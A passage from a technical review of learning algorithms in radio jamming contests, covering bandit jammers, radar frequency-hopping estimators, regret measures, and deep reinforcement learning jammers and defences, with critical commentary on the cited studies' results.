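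Each arm combines a type of jamming signal, an average power and the fraction of time for which the jammer transmits. This fraction matters because strong, short bursts can cause more errors than a weak continuous signal with the same average power. The jammer estimates the share of packets lost from the acknowledgements it overhears between receiver and transmitter. Its reward is the amount by which this share exceeds a target, divided by the power spent, or zero if the share is below the target. This feedback is more direct than many jammers have, but the jammer must be able to intercept and read the acknowledgements to get it.

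There are only a few signal types, but power and transmission time can take any value within a range, and the jammer cannot try infinitely many values. It therefore divides each range into M levels, which gives M² combinations for every signal type. A grid like this is useful only if neighbouring settings give similar results, since otherwise an excellent setting could lie undetected between two poor ones. Most earlier bandit research on continuous options assumed this similarity. Amuru and colleagues prove it for the link's error rates:

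|C(s) − C(s′)| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖^α

Here C(s) is the average reward at setting s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two nearby settings, and L and α are constants.

To choose among the points on the grid, the jammer uses a standard algorithm called UCB1, which gives each arm a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / u)

In this formula, t is the number of rounds played and u is the number of times the jammer has tried the arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the jammer has tried one arm 900 times, for an average of 0.5, and another arm 100 times, for an average of 0.3. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.67, so the jammer tries the apparently worse arm again. Each try shrinks that arm's bonus, so if the arm really is worse, the jammer soon returns to the better one.

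A fine grid contains a setting close to the best one but takes longer to explore. If α is 1, then over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, the loss from missing the best setting is roughly proportional to T/M and the loss from exploring M² combinations to M√T. The two are equal when M is about T^¼, which makes each about T^¾. The jammer should therefore use about 10 levels in 10,000 rounds and about 20 in 160,000. Since it does not know how long the contest will last, it works in stages, each twice as long as the one before and with a finer grid.

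The full bound for n rounds and K signal types is of the order

K · n^((α+2)/(2(α+1))) · (log n)^(α/(2(α+1)))

For α = 1, the average regret shrinks only as fast as n^(−¼), ignoring logarithms. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under a √N bound. The jammer did much better in simulation. Against a static link, it found settings close to the optimum that two of the researchers had previously calculated with full knowledge of the link. A simpler learner with a fixed grid did well only when the grid included a good setting, and twenty levels were enough against one signal format but not another. A variant of the jammer that permanently discards inferior arms needed about 10,000 packets to converge, while the original needed more than 50,000.

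### What weakens when the link changes

Amuru and colleagues prove the same bound for a link they call time-varying, which picks its power and signal format at random in every slot. The probabilities stay the same and don't depend on the jamming. Individual rewards vary more, but each arm's average reward stays constant, so the jammer's problem is still stationary. The researchers leave for future work opponents that respond to the jammer's choices.

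In simulations, the jammer failed to follow a link that changed its strategy quickly, because its averages covered the whole past and most of that data described strategies the link no longer used. The researchers therefore had the jammer learn from windows of 25,000 slots. In the second half of each window, it kept acting on its current averages while collecting new ones, and it switched to the new ones when the window ended. It could then follow a link whose power varied at random, although the resets caused regular dips in the jammer's performance. The regret bound does not cover the windowed version.

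In another test, two links varied their power, one based on its results over the past 50,000 slots and the other over the past 30,000. The jammer followed both satisfactorily, but both links adapted slowly. If a link changed its strategy every thousand slots, the jammer's averages would be mostly outdated even within a single window.

UCB1 is also vulnerable to an opponent that learns. It contains no randomness, so anyone who knows the rewards so far can calculate which arm it will choose next. If the arms were channels, a link that knew the rewards could avoid the jammer in every slot. The guarantee would then no longer hold, because it requires rewards that do not depend on the jammer's next choice.

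### A radar that learns from its echoes

In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) model a frequency-agile radar and a jammer carried by its target. The jammer's digital radio frequency memory records incoming pulses so that the jammer can replay or alter them. In this model, the memory also lets the jammer base its next move on the radar's recent pulses. The radar splits each pulse into four sub-pulses and sends each on one of three frequencies, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. The jammer also chooses a frequency for each sub-pulse and interferes only where the two choices match.

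The radar measures the signal quality, or SINR, of each sub-pulse and converts the results into a cost between 0 and 1:

cost = (c − average of min(SINR, c)) / c

The constant c is a ratio high enough to make detection very likely. Capping each sub-pulse at c prevents an exceptionally clear one from compensating for a jammed one. If clear sub-pulses reached c and jammed ones contributed nothing, the cost would equal the jammed fraction of the pulse. For example, if the radar sends four sub-pulses on frequencies 1, 2, 2, 3 and the jammer sends on 1, 1, 2, 2, the radar loses its first and third sub-pulses, and the cost is one half.

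The radar's policy assigns a probability x(a) to each pattern a. After every pulse, the radar updates these probabilities by the multiplicative-weights rule:

new x(a) = x(a) · e^(−η · cost(a)) / (sum of the same product over all patterns)

The learning rate η determines how strongly the radar reacts. Suppose η is one half and there are only two patterns, each with probability one half. If one pattern would have incurred a loss of 1 and the other 0, their probabilities become 38 and 62 percent. Repeated failures make a pattern rare, but its probability never reaches zero. Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) proves that the average loss under this rule comes close to that of the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. Online convex optimisation is the more general problem of repeatedly choosing a point from a convex set before learning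 the loss. Here, the set consists of all probability distributions over patterns.

### Estimating the costs that the radar cannot see

The update requires the losses of all 81 patterns, but the radar transmits only one pattern per pulse and cannot measure how clear the echo would have been on frequencies it did not use. The standard solution, an algorithm called Exp3, divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that pattern and sets the estimates for all other patterns to zero. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. If all patterns are equally likely, one with a loss of 0.5 gets an estimate of 40.5 in an average of one pulse out of 81 and zero in the rest. The resulting regret bound is on the order of √(N · 81 · log 81).

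Liu and colleagues reduce the noise by using what the radar knows about the jammer. Their first estimator models the jammer's actions. The radar identifies from the received signal which frequencies the jammer used. It also estimates the power of the echo, the jamming and the background noise, and from these it can calculate the cost of any of the 81 patterns against that jamming. One pulse then provides information about every pattern, which removes the factor of 81 from inside the square root:

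static regret ≤ 2 · √((σ² + 1) · N · log 81)

The term σ² allows for errors in the power estimates. If it is negligible, static regret (regret in the usual sense) is at most about 419 after 10,000 pulses, or 0.042 per pulse. This bound holds for any jammer that chooses its frequencies without seeing the current pulse.

The method requires the radar to identify the jammer's frequency on every sub-pulse, including those the jammer missed. That is close to the perfect sensing that Gwon and colleagues assumed for their radio networks. The method also requires that the jammer would have used the same frequencies if the radar had sent a different pattern. This could fail in the example above, because the jammer's 1, 1, 2, 2 is also what a jammer would send if it copied the radar's 1, 2, 2, 3 with a delay of one sub-pulse. Such a jammer would have sent different frequencies against another pattern,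 so the calculated costs of the other 80 patterns would be wrong.

The second estimator assumes that the jammer chooses its frequencies by a fixed, possibly random rule that depends only on the last k rounds. For each history of k rounds, the radar counts how often the jammer followed it with each action, and uses these counts to predict the next cost of each pattern. The radar also keeps a separate set of probabilities x(a) for each history, much as the Q-learning link kept one row of its table for each previous channel.

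A fixed strategy is too weak a benchmark for a radar that can respond to the situation. The alternating link in the two-channel game, for instance, earned 2 units per slot against the jammer that always struck the last channel used. Staying on the better channel against the same strikes would have earned 1.5, so the link's regret was negative. Liu and colleagues therefore use universal regret, which compares the radar with the best pattern for each individual round, given the probabilities with which the jammer was choosing its frequencies in that round. Their bound is

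universal regret ≤ 2 · √((σ² + 1) · N · H · log 81)

where H is the number of possible histories. The proof sorts the rounds by history. Within each group the jammer's probabilities are constant, so the ordinary bound applies to the group. If the N rounds divide equally among H groups, each contributes regret proportional to √(N/H), and the total is proportional to H · √(N/H) = √(NH).

If a history contains both sides' patterns over two rounds, the number of histories, H, is 81⁴, or about 43 million. Since the cost is never more than 1 per pulse, the bound is informative only once it falls below N. That takes about 757 million pulses, or nearly nine days at the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses per second. If the jammer's rule uses only the radar's last two patterns, H falls to 6,561 and the time needed falls to about two minutes.

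### Simulated jammers that react without learning

Liu and colleagues tested the two estimators against three jammers and compared them with Exp3 and a deep Q-network. The first jammer chose among three patterns with fixed probabilities and never used the third frequency. The other two reacted to the last two rounds. The second jammer combined frequencies from set positions in the radar's last two pulses, so its next pattern was fully determined. The third jammed the whole pulse on the most common frequency in the recent history with probability 0.7 and on the second most common with probability 0.3. The table shows roughly how many pulses each method needed to reach an SINR of 3 decibels consistently, where the maximum average was 3.35.

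| Jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Model of the jammer's actions | Model of the jammer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Reacts, no randomness | not reached | 200,000 | not reached | 1,200 |
| Reacts, some randomness | not reached | 1,200,000 | not reached | 2,200 |

The radar that modelled the jammer's rule learned to counter the two reacting jammers in one or two seconds of simulated time. The deep Q-network needed more than three minutes against one and 20 minutes against the other. Exp3 and the action model never reached the target against either jammer because they use the same probabilities in every situation, a handicap they share with a link that ignores its own last move.

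In the theory, the radar learns a separate strategy for each two-pulse history, but learning that way cannot produce these speeds. In 1,200 pulses, the radar can visit less than a fifth of the 6,561 histories of its own patterns alone. The result of 8 pulses is even harder to reconcile with the full set, since nearly every history would be new. The simulated radar presumably used a much coarser record of the past. *Radar Anti-Jamming Strategy Learning via Domain-Knowledge Enhanced Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a shorter precursor that introduced both estimators, acknowledges that the set of patterns grows exponentially and that learning the jammer's rule would need a more efficient method. With ten frequencies instead of three, the radar would have 10,000 patterns and 100 million two-pulse histories of its own.

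The two reacting jammers follow rules that never change, so a radar that keeps track of the last two rounds faces a stationary problem. Liu and colleagues call these jammers non-stationary because the probabilities of their next moves vary from round to round. The reacting jammer in the 2024 precursor also followed a fixed rule, with a memory of three rounds. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) includes a radar example with a jammer it calls adaptive, but this jammer also follows a fixed rule, choosing each frequency in proportion to a count taken from the radar's last ten pulses.

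A radar can beat such a jammer by following a predictable cycle. Suppose the jammer that targets the two most common frequencies counts only the radar's own pulses. A radar that sends one whole pulse on frequency 1, the next on 2, the next on 3 and then repeats avoids the jammer every time, because the jammer always attacks one of the two frequencies that the radar has just left. This policy has no universal regret, but a jammer that learned the cycle would hit every sub-pulse. The simulations measured how quickly the radar adapts to a fixed rule, and did not include a new jammer trained to beat the radar's learned policy.

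### From low regret to equilibrium

If both sides keep their static regret low, their average policies approach an equilibrium, even if neither side tries to calculate one. The argument is short. Let u be the link's average payoff over all rounds. The payoff of a fixed choice over those rounds depends only on how often the opponent made each move, which is what the opponent's average policy records. So the two average regrets are:

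link's regret = (best payoff available against the jammer's average policy) − u

jammer's regret = u − (payoff that the link's average policy guarantees)

Adding them cancels u:

sum of regrets = (best payoff against the jammer's average policy) − (guaranteed payoff of the link's average policy)

The right-hand side is called the duality gap. The value of the game always lies between its two terms, so the gap is the exploitability of the link's average policy plus that of the jammer's. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this theorem to Freund and Schapire, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a similar proof. The theorem also implies the minimax theorem, because learners with vanishing regret exist and they make the difference between the two terms shrink to zero.

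The six-slot loop in the two-channel game illustrates the identity. The link's regret was 1/6 of a unit per slot and the jammer's was 2/6, which sum to 0.5. On average, the link used the better channel half the time and the jammer covered it two thirds of the time. The best response to the jammer's average policy earns 1 unit per slot, and the link's average policy guarantees 0.5, so the gap is also 0.5. Those two learners had no regret guarantee, and the gap never closed. If a jammer and a radar each chose among 81 patterns with the action model's regret bound, each would have an average regret of at most 0.042 after 10,000 pulses. Their average policies would be within 0.084 of equilibrium on the 0-to-1 cost scale.

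Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information, relies on the same principle. But the guarantee is for the average policy, while a radio in the field transmits according to its current policy, which may never settle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of low-regret algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of very small steps. It proves that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. One measure of the players' distance from equilibrium stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

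For the two-channel game, where the link uses the better channel with probability p and the jammer covers it with probability q, the constant is

¼ ln p + ¾ ln(1 − p) + ¾ ln q + ¼ ln(1 − q)

With this constant, if both sides begin with equal probabilities, the link's use of the better channel swings between about 4 and 61 percent forever, and the jammer's coverage of that channel swings between about 39 and 96 percent. Over each complete cycle, the averages are exactly the equilibrium shares of 25 and 75 percent. Yet a jammer that knew the link's current policy could hold the link to 0.39 units per slot when its use of the better channel is highest and to 0.13 when it is lowest, compared with the game's value of 0.75. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that regret alone is not enough to detect this problem, because learners that cycle can have regret as low as learners that settle.

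More recent work, such as *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026), therefore measures the gap of the average policies separately from the gap of the latest ones. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that the total gap of the policies actually played equals the sum of both sides' dynamic regrets, which compare each player in every round with a best response to the opponent's current policy. Dynamic regret is essentially the universal regret of the 2026 radar. If both the radar and the jammer had low universal regret, their current policies would be close to equilibrium most of the time. However, the radar's bound assumes a jammer with a fixed rule, so it does not apply when the jammer also learns.

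### Regret against an opponent that would have reacted

Static and universal regret both hold the opponent's moves fixed, which makes sense only if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* explains that when the opponent reacts, the benchmark is the result in a strange situation where the learner secretly makes different moves while the opponent responds to the original ones.

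A learner can then have low regret and still perform very badly. Suppose a jammer can briefly block every channel and does so whenever the link used channel A in the previous slot. A link that stays on A gets nothing through after the first slot, but its regret, as usually measured, hardly grows, because every other channel was blocked in those slots too. The link would not have been jammed if it had stayed on channel B.

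Policy regret avoids this error by accounting for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative choice, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. The proof in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* uses an opponent that remembers only the learner's first move. Such a jammer could block every channel forever if the link starts on channel A and never jam if it starts elsewhere. A link that starts on A can't recover, whatever it learns later.

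A learner can achieve low policy regret if the losses its opponent sets depend only on the learner's current move and the m moves before it. The same article shows how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to this case. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds, so that the effects of earlier actions die away, then updates once using the block's average loss. A regret bound proportional to √T for T rounds becomes a policy regret bound proportional to T^⅔, so cutting the bound on average policy regret per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for ordinary regret.

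This conversion is poorly suited to jamming. It compares the learner only with fixed actions, and a fixed channel is usually a bad choice against a jammer that reacts. If the jammer always strikes the last channel used, staying on either channel of the two-channel game earns nothing after the first slot. A link that also earned nothing would have almost no policy regret by this measure, although it could have earned 2 units per slot by alternating. The conversion also requires the link to repeat each channel for a whole block, and this jammer strikes every repeat.

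Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define a more demanding benchmark in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. It compares the learner with an alternative strategy that can use the history of play and change over time, while the opponents respond to the history that strategy would produce. They prove that low regret on this measure is impossible without limits on both sides' memory and on how much the alternative strategy changes. Their experiments use games such as Stag Hunt, where two players gain by cooperating. A jammer and a link have almost nothing to gain from cooperation, but the same limits on memory would apply.

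Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains a regret bound proportional to √T, apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the game, for learners that see only part of the state. The opponent in this model responds to the learner's current and recent policies by a fixed rule. A jammer that retrained from scratch after every episode, using only the link's last few policies, could fit this model. The theorem also requires similar policies to provoke similar responses, and a jammer that always plays an exact best response violates this condition. In the two-channel game, such a jammer attacks only the poorer channel if the link uses the better one 24 percent of the time, but only the better channel if the link uses it 26 percent of the time. The switch occurs at the equilibrium share of 25 percent, which is the policy a cautious link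 would want to learn.

If the jammer always plays a best response, the link's best fixed policy is the equilibrium policy, because it has the highest guaranteed payoff. The link's average policy regret is then the value of the game minus the average payoff that its own policies guarantee, which is the average exploitability of those policies. A bound on policy regret therefore also bounds the average exploitability of the policies the radio uses, which a static regret bound does not do.

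## A learning jammer against a learning radio, 2020

The jammer of 2014 and the radar of 2026 had regret guarantees, but neither faced an opponent that learned. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a deep reinforcement learning agent on each side, without such guarantees. Researchers had already trained adversarial policies of this kind to beat agents in other games. The Syracuse University group believed it was the first to study a radio and a jammer that both used deep reinforcement learning against each other.

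### Two learners on sixteen channels

The radio can use 16 channels, of which two are good in any time slot. The good pairs follow a fixed sequence, which advances to the next pair with probability 0.95 in each slot and otherwise stays on the same pair. The radio isn't given the sequence. It picks one channel per slot and observes only whether that channel was good. The reward is 1 for a good channel and −1 for a bad one. The radio keeps its last 16 observations to infer the pattern.

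Its learning method comes from Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access*. An actor-critic agent has two neural networks. The actor gives each channel a probability, and the critic estimates V(O), the total discounted reward that the radio can expect given its recent observations O. After each slot, the critic calculates

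δ = r + γ · V(O′) − V(O)

where r is the reward and O′ the updated observations. Q-learning corrects its table with a similar difference. If δ is positive, the slot went better than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to make the same choice in similar circumstances. If δ is negative, the actor becomes less likely to repeat it. In the 2019 tests, a deep Q-network did about as well as this method with 16 channels but could not cope with 64.

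A radio that knew the sequence would move to the next pair after a success. After a failure, it would stay where it was, because the sequence must have paused and the radio's channel would be due next. Either choice would succeed 95 percent of the time. After 500,000 slots of training, the radio that Wang and colleagues used also succeeded about 95 percent of the time, so it had learned the pattern almost perfectly. When it explored at random in 10 percent of slots, it still succeeded more than 85 percent of the time.

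The jammer is also an actor-critic agent. It picks one channel per slot without seeing the radio's current choice, and it begins with no knowledge of the sequence or of the radio's policy. It then receives feedback on whether the radio was on the same channel and whether the radio's transmission succeeded. Its reward is highest when it matches the radio on a good channel and lowest when it misses the radio there, so in effect it learns to predict the radio. It trained for 200,000 slots by listening without transmitting. The radio was easy to predict because, apart from random exploration, it always took the channel its actor rated highest.

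### Why the jammer keeps stopping

This jammer alternates between attacking and listening. If it always attacked in the same way, the radio would face a stable problem and could eventually learn to work around it.

When an attack begins, the choices the radio has learned to make start to fail. The radio cannot distinguish a jammed good channel from a bad one, so δ turns negative and the actor moves away from good channels to others, most of which are bad. Meanwhile the jammer stops updating its own networks, because learning to predict an erratic radio would degrade what it has already learned. It stops jamming before the radio can settle on a new policy. The old policy is then the best one again, and the radio soon returns to it. The jammer has already learned to predict that policy, so it reloads its initial networks, retrains for only 200 slots and attacks again.

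In each phase, the radio learns behavior that is wrong for the next. Littman had warned that an opponent could exploit a learner's continual adaptation, and the jammer does this through timing alone.

The researchers considered the radio with 10 percent exploration the stronger opponent. Under these attacks its success rate averaged 14 percent and was 20 percent or lower about four fifths of the time. Without exploration, the radio's success rate collapsed as soon as the attack began and recovered only briefly.

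A radio that picked channels at random would find a good one in 2 slots out of 16, or 12.5 percent, though Wang and colleagues do not make this comparison. The exploring radio did more than 70 percentage points better than that before the attack, but its 14 percent under attack was only 1.5 points better.

A jammer that could attack in at most 30 percent of slots held the radio to a success rate of 34.6 percent. If the radio had kept its policy, and every blocked slot would otherwise have been a success, the rate would have fallen by at most 30 points, to about 55 percent. The other 20 points or so must come from the jamming's effect on the radio's observations and learning. The jammer attacked in the slots where its confidence was highest, usually one slot at a time and never more than about ten in a row.

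### Three defences

In the defence experiments, the radio starts to defend itself 400 slots after the first attack.

One defence makes the radio less predictable. The radio ranks the channels by how likely they are to be good, then draws one at random instead of always taking the first. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard feedback technique, adjusts the probabilities of the draw according to the radio's success over the last 10 slots, its success over the last 200, and the change from the 200 before those. The radio concentrates on the top-ranked channels when success is low and uses doubtful ones more often when it is high. Using doubtful channels loses some data but gives the listening jammer a less clear pattern to learn. The defence raised the success rate from 14 to 39 percent. The 39 percent figure depends on the extra assumption that the radio can tell whether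 a channel was good before the jammer hit it. Without that information, the rate was about 30 percent.

Another defence switches between two dissimilar policies. For each policy, Wang and colleagues count how often the radio goes successfully from one channel to another within a few slots, and they call two policies orthogonal if these counts hardly overlap. They train two copies of the radio in turn, steering each away from the other's usual moves but towards the same channels, because a jammer could learn a single combined pattern against both if they used different channels. One of the resulting policies tends to move between neighbouring channels, and the other mostly skips neighbours. Without jamming they succeed 80.5 and 71.5 percent of the time, well below the original policy, so the radio should use them only under attack. Every 2,000 slots it checks its success rate and changes policy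 if the rate has fallen below a threshold such as 40 percent. Its success rate under attack averaged about 52 percent.

In the most successful defence, the radio runs its own imitation jammer, which trains on the same history as the real one and is rewarded for choosing the radio's channel. The radio uses its favourite channel unless the imitation picks it. In that case, the radio chooses a channel at random, with fixed probabilities that give the favourite less than a 50 percent chance. The choice is random because the jammer could learn the simpler rule of always moving to the second choice. With this defence, the success rate rose to about 90 percent. On average, the imitation picked the same channel as the real jammer 82 percent of the time, and changes to its network or its reward made little difference. The method assumes that the real jammer is a similar kind of learner.

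### Telling an attack from a changed environment

The radio's success can drop suddenly because of jamming or because the sequence of good channels has changed. In the second case, the radio should retrain, and a defence against jamming would only hinder it. Wang and colleagues simulated such a change by shuffling the order of the 16 channels.

The imitation defence cannot distinguish jamming from a change in the sequence, since the radio's success rate recovers towards 90 percent in both cases. The pair of dissimilar policies can distinguish them because both policies depend on the original sequence. When the sequence changed, the success rate fell almost to zero, while under jamming it fluctuated around 55 percent and never dropped below 20. A radio whose success rate has fallen can therefore try the two policies first. If the rate recovers, the radio is probably being jammed and can switch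 to the imitation defence. If not, it should retrain without a defence. In a simulated attack, this procedure identified the jammer correctly.

The test has been tried only on a complete reshuffle, which makes both policies fail at once. A smaller change might leave one policy partly working and be mistaken for an attack. If a jammer could suppress both policies, the radio would treat the attack as a change in its environment and retrain undefended, which is when this jammer is most effective.

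### How strong was the attacker?

A second calculation that isn't in the paper gives a figure to compare with the 90 percent. If both sides know which two channels are good, they are playing the game with two equal channels, whose value is one half. If they know only which pair was good in the previous slot, the value is 0.95 × ½, or 0.475. The radio can guarantee this much, but no more, by choosing at random between the two channels that are due to be good next.

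By this standard, feedback-controlled randomisation did worse than a coin toss between the right two channels, and the pair of dissimilar policies did slightly better. The imitation defence achieved nearly twice the value of the game, which is possible only against an attacker that plays badly. A jammer that picked one of the 16 channels at random would hit a fully skilled radio in one slot out of 16 on average, leaving it a success rate of 0.95 × 15/16, or 89 percent. The trained jammer did about as much harm to the imitation defence as this random jammer would.

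A jammer that played a best response to this defence might do much more harm. Whenever the radio's imitation of the jammer does not pick the radio's favourite channel, the radio always uses that channel. A jammer with its own copy of the imitation could jam the channel in exactly those slots. The radio copied the jammer with 82 percent agreement, so a jammer might be able to copy the imitation too.

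Wang and colleagues used a learning jammer, whose networks kept changing during the contest. However, it had learned its initial policy against an undefended radio and returned to that policy in every cycle. It had only 200 slots at a time to correct it, compared with 200,000 for the original training. The researchers did not train a new jammer against any of the finished defences.

The real attacker also sees less than the calculation assumes. It observes one channel per slot and has to infer the sequence, so even its best response might leave the radio with more than half. Jamming makes the sequence harder for the radio to track too. One half is therefore a reference point rather than a forecast of what a stronger jammer would achieve.

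A jammer can be effective even with limited information. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026) designed a learning jammer that treats the receiver as a black box. It overhears acknowledgements but must infer whether the receiver has detected it, partly from a drop in the signal on the channel it is monitoring. In simulations, it was 33 percent more effective and 67 percent stealthier than an earlier learning jammer.

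### Power control and a rotating defence

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021) extended the contest to radios that also choose their transmission power. Two links share four channels of varying quality. In each slot, each link picks a channel and one of five power levels, or stays silent. A deep Q-network is trained centrally for 500,000 slots to maximise the sum rate, the total of log₂(1 + SINR) over the two links. Without jamming, the sum rate is about 8.4.

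The jammer is another deep Q-network. It can block two channels at once and learns the sum rate by eavesdropping on the receivers' feedback. It can't detect which channels the links are using while it transmits, so it occasionally stops for a slot to listen. After only 20,000 slots of training, it had cut the sum rate to less than 1.5, close to the result of an ideal jammer that always hit the right channels.

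Retraining the radios under attack eventually made them perform worse. Their sum rate oscillated for about 500,000 slots and then collapsed. With two channels blocked, the links often interfere with each other on the remaining two, so the reward can be higher when one link stays silent. The network learned to stay silent far too often.

The researchers therefore stop the retraining when it starts to fail. They select the eight versions of the network whose moves overlap least from the dozens saved along the way. The radios then rotate through the eight and retrain each one briefly while it is in use. The average sum rate rose above 5, which was better than the radios achieved against a jammer that chose channels at random.

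The jammer kept learning, so this is a harder test than one against a frozen opponent. But it did worse than chance, so it was not a strong attacker, and the timing suggests it could have done better. A full rotation takes 720,000 slots, or 90,000 for each version. The jammer had originally needed 20,000 slots to learn to beat the radios. If it had started afresh after every switch and learned as fast as before, it could have attacked effectively for most of each version's turn. Instead it kept the low rates of exploration and listening left over from its first training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the defence could work against many types of attack, but they did not train a new attacker against it.

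### Several jammers for each defence

The group's next study, *Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023), came closer to such a test. They observe that most earlier research evaluated a player against only one type of adversary. They simulate a mobile network with five base stations, 30 users and 16 channels, and a jammer that can block up to eight of the channels. The network earns a reward for each request it completes in time and loses the same amount for each one that fails.

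Its new defence keeps five policies and records how well each has done in different situations. It treats these records as a payoff table, calculates an equilibrium, and picks a policy at random using the equilibrium probabilities. Minimax-Q does a similar calculation with single actions instead of whole policies. A penalty for similarity keeps the five policies from converging on the same behaviour.

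The researchers compared this equilibrium mixture with a single policy and with two existing methods for combining policies, APE and CERL. They used the same four methods to build jammers that learned while attacking the network. The table shows the network's average reward when the jammer's power in each channel equals the network's.

| Jammer | Single-policy network | Equilibrium mixture | APE network | CERL network |
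|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90 | 20.08 | 20.07 | 20.08 |
| Single policy | 10.09 | 14.96 | 11.53 | 11.71 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 9.68 | 12.22 | 11.36 | 11.23 |
| APE | 12.93 | 14.44 | 13.23 | 11.42 |
| CERL | 12.38 | 14.53 | 12.53 | 11.28 |

The equilibrium mixture is the best defence against every jammer. Its lead over the next best defence is 3.25 against the single-policy jammer, but only 0.86 when each defence is judged by its worst result. A test against the single-policy jammer alone would therefore have made the lead look almost four times as large. The most damaging jammer can also vary with the conditions. In a second set of tests with much stronger jamming, the single-policy jammer did slightly more harm to the equilibrium mixture than the jammer using its own equilibrium mixture did.

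The lowest figure in each column is only the worst of four results. The network kept adapting while the jammers learned, so no jammer could train against a frozen version of the defence.

### A trained jammer that rarely hits

The jammer is again a trained agent in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, December 2025). The paper models a small battery-powered device that shares five channels with licensed users. In each slot, the device decides whether to transmit or to collect energy from surrounding radio signals. If it transmits, it also chooses a channel and a power level. A separate learner makes each of the three decisions, which worked better than having one learner make them all. The jammer blocks one channel per slot, and its reward is the negative of the device's data rate.

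After about 1,000 training episodes, the jammer hit only around 2.5 percent of the device's transmissions. This apparently excellent defence is hard to reconcile with a game in which both sides choose without seeing the other's move, because a jammer that picks one of five channels at random hits 20 percent of transmissions, whatever the device does. The reported rate at the start of training, close to 100 percent, is equally odd. The device was then choosing at random, so any jammer that couldn't see its choice should have hit about 20 percent of the time.

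The information available to each side may explain both numbers. The jammer observes the global state of the system. The device's observations include an indicator of the jammer's activity in the current slot, and the model requires the device to collect energy instead of transmitting when the jammer is active on its channel. The device may simply have learned to respond to this indicator. The trained jammer still reduced the data rate more than a random one did, perhaps by keeping the device off the best channels.

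Abdolkhani and Hamouda do not report freezing the device's policy and training a new jammer against it. A more basic check would be to remove the indicator, since a real device would not normally know where the jammer was about to strike.

### What a retrained attacker can reveal

The missing test exists for a neighbouring problem, quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a secret key by exchanging quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals causes errors, and a detector stops the exchange if the error rate is too high. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, trained an eavesdropper and a detector in turn for up to 20 rounds, and in each round measured how well a newly trained eavesdropper did against the current detector.

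The results did not settle with any of the three learning algorithms tested. At the middle of three noise levels, the detector contained the eavesdropper on average, but the side with the advantage still changed from round to round. Bagunu concluded that success in a single round is not enough to certify a detector.

In a control experiment, Bagunu repeatedly retrained the eavesdropper against the same frozen detector, and the results varied about as much as they had between rounds. Much of the apparent change in the detector's strength could therefore have come from chance in training the eavesdropper. A useful test of a radio would train many jammers against the same frozen policy and judge the radio by the one that does the most damage.

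## Radar and jammer trained by self-play

Radar researchers adopted self-play, which trains the radar and jammer together, hoping to reach an equilibrium. The radar's equilibrium strategy would limit the damage any jammer could do, including one it had never encountered. The researchers took their algorithms from work on games such as poker, where players also have to act without knowing everything their opponents know.

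### Why several pulses make a tree

Many radars decide whether a target is present by combining the echoes from a group of pulses, so that the target's echoes reinforce each other while the noise does not. The payoff then depends on the whole sequence of choices and is known only after the last pulse, so a payoff table for one pulse can't represent it. For example, the value of using a frequency on the third pulse depends on which earlier echoes came back clear on that frequency.

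*Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) models the contest between the radar and the jammer as an extensive-form game. This is a tree in which each branching point is a decision, each branch is a possible action, and each path from root to tip is a complete history of play, ending in a payoff.

The radar sends four pulses. Each pulse has three sub-pulses, and each sub-pulse can use any of three frequencies, which gives 27 patterns per pulse. The target carries the jammer, which has five options. It can concentrate noise on one of the three frequencies, spread it over a wide band, or intercept the first sub-pulse and then jam its frequency. The payoff is the probability that the radar detects the target.

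Both sides choose at the same time, but a game tree shows moves in sequence. In the model, the radar moves first and the jammer doesn't see its choice, so the jammer can't tell which of the 27 branches it is on. An information state is a set of positions that a player can't distinguish, and the player has to use the same policy at all of them. Only the current move is hidden, because each side learns the other's action from the received signal after each pulse. A real radar or jammer would often fail to identify some of its opponent's earlier actions too.

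Each pulse multiplies the number of possible histories by 27 × 5 = 135, so the tree grows exponentially.

| Pulses | Complete histories | Information states for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 1 |
| 2 | 18,225 | 136 |
| 3 | 2.5 million | 18,361 |
| 4 | 332 million | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 45 billion | 335 million |

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

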